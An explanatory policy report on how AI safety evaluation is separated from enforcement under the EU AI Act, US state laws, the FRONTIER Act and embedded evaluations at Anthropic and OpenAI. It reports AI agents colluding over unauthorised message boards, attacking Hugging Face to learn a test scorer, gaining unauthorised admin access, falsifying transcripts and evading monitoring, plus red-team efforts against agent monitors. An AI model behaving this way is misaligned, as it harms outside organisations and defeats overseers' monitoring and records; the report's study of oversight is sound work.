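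If the developer's answers are not enough to judge whether it has complied, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk, for example after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can insist on access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 it can then tell the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market.

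The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to let evaluators use its model, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

The act has no information barrier between evaluators and enforcers, and it allows evaluations for two purposes, one of which is checking compliance. Its confidentiality rules protect a developer's trade secrets from outsiders, but an engineer who explains a fault to the AI Office is explaining it to the enforcer. The developer can see the Commission's preliminary findings and reply before any fine, as countries can when the Commission audits regional funds. It can also appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

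### A partial division in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest systems to assess and reduce risks themselves and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The same ministry can investigate suspected breaches, order a company to correct them and fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The act also provides for a safety institute, which studies risks and evaluation methods and has no power to punish.

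However, the institute works under the same ministry, so the tasks are separated more than the organisations are. The ministry also receives the developers' own risk assessments directly. The small fines may affect developers' candour more than the organisational structure does, since a large developer would hardly notice one. The government also said it would wait at least a year before imposing any.

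### States that rely on developers' own reports

California and New York have developers evaluate themselves and report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups their laws with parts of the EU's AI Act because all generally require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law does not require an outside audit. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

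The emergency office cannot sue anyone under this law, but it may pass incident reports to other state agencies, so a developer cannot assume that enforcers won't see its report. Enforcers can also use laws not written for AI, as California's attorney general did in suing OpenAI.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

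### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's SB 315 requires many of the same disclosures, but large developers must also hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits become compulsory a year later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that employees who raise safety concerns will have confidential reporting channels and protection from retaliation.

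The auditors under Illinois's frontier AI law will have no power to fine anyone. The bill gives enforcement to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before Pritzker signed it. Private citizens cannot sue under the law.

Much of the information will still reach the enforcers. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains that developers must report critical incidents to the emergency agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, and must regularly send the emergency agency summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the law also has rules for publishing audit results. An auditor cannot punish a breach she finds, but the attorney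 general may read what she writes about it.

### Legal protection as a reward for verification

Some states have considered rewarding developers that submit to outside checks. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a pilot in Connecticut, where the consumer protection department may approve up to five private bodies to certify AI developers. A certificate would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it from liability.

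California's SB 813 proposed shielding developers from certain lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general. LawAI writes that the bill failed this session, but another report said the governor signed it on 9 September. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

These private bodies cannot fine a developer, but they could deprive it of valuable protection in court by refusing a certificate. A developer might therefore be as guarded with a certifier as with an inspector. LawAI worries instead that developers would usually choose and pay their certifiers. It would rather make developers buy liability insurance, so that the insurers who judged the risk would have their own money at stake.

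California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, proposed that auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their conduct.

### Two outside checks in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply nationwide to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The larger developers would face two separate outside checks. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July.

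The first is an annual audit of whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. It would apply to developers that had made more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial stake in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a private "independent verification organization" to judge whether their framework, and their precautions more generally, were good enough. This is closer to evaluation, as the term is used in public finance, because a company could follow its framework perfectly and still fail if the framework was too weak.

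A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers. The June draft had given that job to CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). At least every six months, verifiers would have to send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer could redact the public version but not the government's copy.

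Under the bill, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to record weaknesses even when the developer paying them would prefer they did not.

### What a verifier may report, and what she must

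If the evaluator in the opening example worked for a licensed verifier, she would describe the gap in the company's monitoring in her report and recommend a fix. The company would have 14 days to tell her what it will do, and she would then have seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of getting her report, the company would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of her main findings, along with her opinion.

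The bill penalises developers for breaking specific duties, so the company would owe a fine for its weak monitor only if the weakness breached the company's own framework or the Commerce Department's minimum rules for such frameworks. Commerce could also write regulations requiring some repairs.

If the company refused to show her the monitor's logs, however, it would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill allows but does not require her to refer that refusal to the US attorney general and to any state attorneys general who have signed up to receive referrals. This optional referral covers only breaches of the verification rules, such as denying access or failing to respond to a report.

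If she concluded that one of the company's models was so poorly protected that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", she would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

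The bill therefore requires a verifier to refer dangers but lets her decide whether to refer disobedience. She could keep quiet about a minor refusal to preserve a good relationship with the company's staff, but not about a looming disaster. The company would have to give her access "upon request", so an engineer who knew about the gap and did not mention it would not be breaking that rule unless the verifier had asked for something that would reveal it.

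### Who would see the evidence

Verifiers, the Under Secretary, the Secretary and the attorney general would each have a different job under the FRONTIER Act, but little would stop information from moving between them. The attorney general could ask to see a verifier's full report and the material behind it, but would get only a redacted report of the yearly compliance audit. A developer would thus have less protection from a prosecutor when it discussed the weaknesses of its safeguards with a verifier than when an auditor checked its compliance. One would expect a law meant to encourage frank evaluation to give more protection to the discussions with the verifier.

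Reports of critical safety incidents would go to the Under Secretary within 72 hours through a confidential channel, and only staff with a specific need could read them. But state attorneys general could also sign up to receive these reports, and those who did could sue. The bill has no rule like the one that stops the Federal Aviation Administration from using a pilot's report to NASA against the pilot.

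It does protect some testing. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, but not if it does so in an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour. A developer could run such a test without creating a reportable incident, so it would have less reason to avoid testing than the developer in the earlier example, which faced a penalty for whatever it found.

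The Foundation for American Innovation supports the bill and approves of limiting Commerce to setting licensing criteria and intervening when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Those limits might reassure developers, but the attorney general's access to the evidence might worry them more.

### A bill in the middle of a rewrite

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

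The July version would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting, which could prevent Illinois's audits from starting. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that an outline Trahan released on 19 November would let more protective state laws survive. She had not published the full text by the end of November.

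The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025, an executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules take precedence over state AI laws that conflict with them. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these actions is a statute. California, New York and Illinois can keep their laws unless Congress or the courts intervene.

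A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, focuses more on stopping dangerous systems than on evaluating them. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Companies would have to report certain incidents within 15 days, but not those in structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in began in such a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model. An exemption that protects testing can therefore also exclude the incidents that regulators most want to hear about.

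### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both keep their promise even if one hired a team for six months and the other for a week.

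The outside evaluator reports to the board committee, which is supposed to ensure the company fixes any problems. The accord does not require anyone to share the findings with the government. Developers therefore have less to fear from being candid, but a board could ignore a finding it disliked without penalty. The signatories accepted that this might change. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes them as writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps". Trump has also said he was considering a 10-member committee to oversee AI safety, but has not said what powers it would have.

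### A FINRA for AI

Some proposals would have the AI industry fund a permanent body to review its models. The usual template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for these firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a Frontier AI Standards Body on this model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe how it would work. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but later required to release a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published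 his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

A full copy of FINRA would combine testing, compliance checks and sanctions in one body. Even if that body couldn't issue fines, it could hold up a release once companies needed its review to release a model, much as the controller in the miners' example could stop a payment. Developers would then have a commercial reason to show it as little as possible.

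### A different kind of separation

In an article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and colleagues accept that a FINRA-style body could work, but they would divide it into safety specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation, with separate structures and funding.

Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and only funders outside the AI industry should pay for them. Infrastructure is the shared equipment and software for testing, which companies could fund because every evaluator would use it. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations. The article suggests pairing RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights nonprofit.

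This split is meant to keep companies from shaping the standards they are judged by, whereas separating evaluation from enforcement is meant to make companies less afraid of being judged. A government could do either without the other. It could fund the specifications itself and still let evaluators impose fines, or it could take away evaluators' power to punish and let companies write the tests.

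Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would punish a developer that failed. They propose making ratings public, keeping findings confidential to the company and classifying details of dangerous capabilities. These rules are meant to protect national security, but the confidential tier could also work as an information barrier if enforcement staff had no right to see it. They would also tie companies' funding commitments to access, including access to unreleased models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

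### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who checks compliance | Who can punish | What information may pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute, by invitation | Nobody | Nobody | No statute limits what the institute tells the government |
| US federal reviews | CAISI and other officials, by invitation | Nobody | Nobody | Unclear while the framework is confidential |
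| EU AI Act | Developers, the AI Office and its experts | AI Office | European Commission | No barrier between evaluation and enforcement |
| South Korea | Developers; a safety institute studies methods | Science ministry | Science ministry | Developers send risk assessments to the ministry |
| California SB 53 | Developers | No outside auditor | Attorney general | Emergency office may pass on incident reports |
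| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers | No outside auditor | Attorney general | Incident reports go to a state office |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developers | Private auditor | Attorney general and emergency agency | Both enforcers get incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Developers; licensed verifiers judge safeguards | Private auditor | Attorneys general and Commerce Secretary | Verifiers may refer breaches and must refer imminent catastrophic risk |
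| White House accord | Companies and outside evaluators | Internal teams and outside auditors | Nobody | Findings go to a board committee |
| Hassabis's proposal | Industry-funded body | Undecided | Body could block release once review is compulsory | Undecided |
| Nguyen and colleagues' proposal | Public-interest institutions | Undecided | Undecided | Separate public, confidential and classified tiers |

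## How open have AI developers been with outside evaluators?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work in their offices and study systems the public cannot see. Both companies shared far more than the evaluators could publish, and OpenAI also controlled which of its staff some of them could meet. None of the evaluators could fine or sue the companies, so their experience shows how candid developers are with evaluators who cannot punish them.

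### Three weeks at Anthropic

In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR (2026), and Anthropic soon patched some of them. METR concluded that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

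Anthropic received a 26-page report, some METR staff could read a redacted version, and the public got a short post. The researcher had therefore learned things that METR could not share even with all its employees.

Anthropic had good reasons to be open on these terms. It learned about faults before they caused harm, and it received records of covert attacks, which METR expected would help it improve its monitoring. It also risked little embarrassment, because the details stayed private. This resembles the earlier example of a developer that gains by testing because it faces no penalty for the results. But the researcher examined only some of Anthropic's monitoring systems, and a good result for those is weak evidence about the rest.

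### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack was a harder test of openness because the outsiders were examining a failure that had already harmed another company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and the terms of their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them came from METR, and the third, from Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days there. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

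OpenAI gave outside evaluators about 1,300 transcripts of what its agents had done, including their raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had set up to communicate. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered the evaluators' questions in some depth. The agents had been taking a test of hacking skill and were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

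OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the attack, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. The agreed questions also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems, and whether its investigation and planned fixes were adequate. A regulator or court would probably have been most interested in those subjects.

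On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps in a follow-up request, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the main message board and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The investigators then substantially expanded and revised their report. Nothing they wrote suggests that OpenAI had been hiding the other transcripts, but the first set might have looked much the same if it had been.

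The investigators also checked whether they now had nearly all the relevant records. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their files were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other evaluators could use the same method to check a company's records against each other, although in this case both sets came from OpenAI. The agents had also falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments, so even an honest company may hand over unreliable records.

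The three investigators could not read so much material in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The agents doing the analysis made mistakes, and the investigators could not rule out that some had misled them deliberately. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of the model, worth roughly $400,000.

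### What the investigators could tell the public

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

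The evaluators acknowledged that their judgement calls during drafting and redaction were affected by concern that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, though they stood by their conclusions. A company may share more with an evaluator who cannot punish it, but that evaluator may disclose less to the public if she also depends on the company's invitation.

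The separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system had stricter terms. The Straits Times reports that the two researchers had an escort on site and used devices that never left the premises. They could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They finished on 11 August, but their summary did not appear until 22 October. OpenAI had been expanding the system during the review, so the summary described an earlier version.

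### The promises of September

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" the same day. Amodei also wanted evaluators to be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".

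On 18 September, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic expects that it and Accenture will each invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

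The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, had endorsed embedded assessments and set out minimum conditions for making them credible, as Charnock and colleagues note. On the day of the Accenture announcement, a public letter appeared with more than 100 AI researchers among its signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the signatories asked that frontier AI companies not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them. They also wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with those companies, pay that does not depend on their findings, control over those findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

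Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture's business ties to Anthropic seem to conflict with one of these conditions. The ties include a joint group under a partnership from December 2025. Anthropic is also paying for Faculty's work, although the objection in the letter was only to payment that depends on the findings. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run.

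David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, the companies' executives do not fund it either.

### The dispute over publication

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking much more control over publication than their promises suggested. The report, carried by The Indian Express, relies on unnamed sources. Two of them said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

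Both companies disputed parts of this description. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

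OpenAI's description broadly matches the Hugging Face report but not the monitoring review, whose reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Trade secrets and safety evidence can be hard to separate. For example, a description of how a company trained a model might help a competitor copy the model and also explain why it misbehaves.

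By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible, according to one of Reuters's sources. A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

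Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories the two sides defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes this arrangement as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier have similar freedom to publish but less access. Those in the lowest tier do narrow studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

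The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest tier. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic lists freedom to publish without prior restrictions among the four things that evaluators of advanced models need. SecureBio does not have that freedom, though Anthropic says it will consider giving it more freedom after its current review.

Infobae also reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' access better than the consequences of their findings, because bank examiners work for regulators that can also take action against the bank.

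Redactions alone can remove a great deal, as they did from METR's October study of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each firm's role. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine the alignment of models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which models learn from rewards for their behaviour, and assess its monitoring. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour during training.

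Goodfire is the least like an outside inspector, because its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to volunteer, but argues that the agreements fall well short of what Altman had promised.

OpenAI has limited what outside assessors can examine. It acknowledged that METR's study would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones reports that Transluce may use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale.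 She told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the earlier monitoring review. Its six-person team will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

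| Assessment in 2026 | Team and time on site | What the public gets | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | 1 person, 3 weeks | Short post | Full report stayed private |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, July–August | 2 people, about 3 weeks | Broad summary | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, July–August | 3 people, 6 days | Long report | OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the evaluators could say if it was important |
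| METR at Anthropic, from October | 6 people, ongoing | METR's risk assessments | Anthropic has no veto but can make narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | 6 people, 4 months | Two reports | OpenAI can redact confidential information, and Apollo can explain the effect |

Evaluators gained time, staff and freedom to discuss redactions during the year. The threat of punishment grew over the same months, as federal investigators looked into the companies and California prepared its case against OpenAI. If that threat made developers less willing to admit outsiders, other pressures outweighed it. OpenAI linked its agreements to the White House accord, and both companies needed to repair public trust after the summer's incidents. They might have offered even more access without the investigations, or less without these other pressures.

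This history also covers only two developers, both of which volunteered to let evaluators in, so they may be more open than the industry as a whole. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed support for embedded assessments, but their support does not show what either company would let an evaluator see.

### Which employees may talk

Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly opposite rules for conversations between staff and embedded evaluators. Anthropic's employees can share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from the excluded categories, so an engineer with a concern needs to check only whether the subject is excluded. An OpenAI engineer who is not on Apollo's pre-approved list may have to reveal to her employer that she wants to talk.

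Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule guards against publishing rumours, but it gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish facts that only OpenAI's staff know.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, may have made its other staff more cautious. OpenAI announced the dismissals on 1 October, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. All three had spoken publicly about AI safety, and two had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

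Three employees fired by OpenAI say the company used a pretext to dismiss them. One of them, Balesni, wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that he feared OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues.

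OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In the statement, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and promised to continue embedding outside assessors. It embedded assessors in November, including METR, so Balesni's fear about METR did not come true.

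Neither side has published enough evidence to settle why OpenAI fired them, but employees have reason to be more careful whichever side is right. Those who believe Balesni will see talking to evaluators as dangerous, while those who believe OpenAI will see it as dangerous outside the approved procedure. In either case, the fact that METR and Redwood have no legal power would not protect an employee.

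### How quickly the public learned of incidents

Evaluators can investigate an incident only after somebody has noticed it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI then had outside investigators on site within nine days, and their report appeared on 26 August.

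Earlier warning signs took longer to become public. OpenAI disclosed at the Black Hat security conference in August that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. An agent had also gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June, more than two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues do not establish when OpenAI's managers learned of either, so the delay could reflect slow detection, slow disclosure or both.

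Anthropic disclosed its three breaches on 30 July, although they dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public waited up to about three months to learn of them, far longer than for news of the Hugging Face attack. The longer wait does not show that Anthropic was less candid than OpenAI, because the breaches had at first gone undetected and Hugging Face had its own reasons to speak up quickly.

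More incidents came to light after the Hugging Face attack. ITPro mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among a wave of similar admissions. KJZZ reports that OpenAI spent months reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying organisations they had affected. Such a review is good evidence of candour, because it can uncover incidents that no outsider would have found. A company that searches hard will also appear to have a worse record than one that does not.

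By November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was citing 80 incidents at OpenAI as evidence of a "loss of control". In his lawsuit he also relies on OpenAI's own account of its monitoring failures, which gives other developers a reason to worry about what they disclose. But staying silent about the Hugging Face attack would have done OpenAI little good once the victim had gone public.

The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents too, but it cannot punish the company, whereas the FTC may be able to.

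### Secrecy without a power to punish

Developers have reasons for secrecy even when an evaluator cannot punish them. Neither METR nor Redwood could fine OpenAI, yet OpenAI cut most of the raw reasoning from their public report and kept the full monitoring review private. Anthropic withheld its models' architecture from METR and the best evidence about its research speed from the public. Both companies most often said they were protecting information that competitors could use. Anthropic also worries about helping malicious actors. Some secrecy would probably remain even if a law kept everything an evaluator learned from being used in court.

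Fear of sanctions may still explain some of these limits. An attorney general or a private plaintiff can read anything an evaluator publishes, and a company has little reason to admit that it redacted something to keep it from them. The exclusion of legally privileged information from METR's access is an open precaution against this risk. OpenAI may have left questions out of the Hugging Face investigation for the same reason, or just to keep a two-day visit manageable.

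There is no comparison yet of what the same developer tells evaluators with and without legal powers over it. The EU's AI Office, which has such powers, and METR, which does not, could examine a company's monitoring system at about the same time. Researchers could then count the faults that staff volunteered to each. They would have to leave out documents that the AI Office had demanded, since those would reflect its legal powers and not the company's candour. They would also need to know what each evaluator had asked, and whether the second already knew about the first one's findings.

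Faults that surfaced later would show what the developer had told neither the safety evaluator nor the auditor. Confidentiality is the obstacle, because researchers would need to see both sets of private findings. The developer might also behave differently if it knew that someone would compare them.

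## What is the case for giving evaluators enforcement power?

METR can read Anthropic's internal documents because Anthropic agreed to let it. American banks must give their examiners access, and the examiners' agencies can also fine banks or remove their executives. Supporters of similar powers for AI evaluators argue that evaluators with only voluntary access see too little and that companies can ignore what they find. They also say that there are too few experts to staff separate evaluation and enforcement bodies, and that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill soften their findings. Bank supervision combines evaluation with enforcement, and its record provides evidence about most of these claims.

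### How bank examiners work

Examiners stationed inside the largest American banks can question staff and require them to hand over nearly any record, from loan files to board minutes, including records the bank would never have volunteered. Lying to the examiners or obstructing their work is a crime.

In return, the law keeps most of what examiners learn secret. The regulator owns the examination report, and the bank may not publish it. A bank can also show examiners its lawyers' confidential advice without losing the right to withhold that advice from people who sue it. This secrecy matters because a bank may fear publicity more than a fine, since bad news can lead depositors to withdraw their money.

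However, the secrecy does not protect the bank from its regulator. When examiners find a weakness, they record it as a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. The matter usually stays open until examiners confirm that the bank has fixed it, and they may reclassify it as urgent if the bank is too slow, according to a supervisory letter that the Federal Reserve (2023) released. These warnings are private and carry no fine, as Banking Dive reports, but a bank that ignores them may face a public enforcement action, which generally includes a fine.

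A bank therefore has less reason to hide a weakness than if examiners fined it for every one they found. It still has some reason to be guarded, because examiners work for the agency that can penalise it for violating the law.

### Asking for what nobody has mentioned

Outsiders can learn about a public chatbot from its users, independent researchers and competitors, but they lack these sources for a model that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how the EU's AI Act, the California and New York laws and a federal bill treat internal models. They found that a regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company before it demands information, but with internal models it may need that information, such as how much computing power went into training, to establish that the law applies.

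The federal bill, introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But the department would have to know which companies to ask. The bill's ban on releasing a model that breaks its rules would not apply to a model that is never released, so a developer could ignore its duties for years without anyone noticing. New York's law makes large developers register, which identifies them but not the models they run. Officials in New York and California will receive summaries of internal risks but will have no independent way to check them against the underlying tests.

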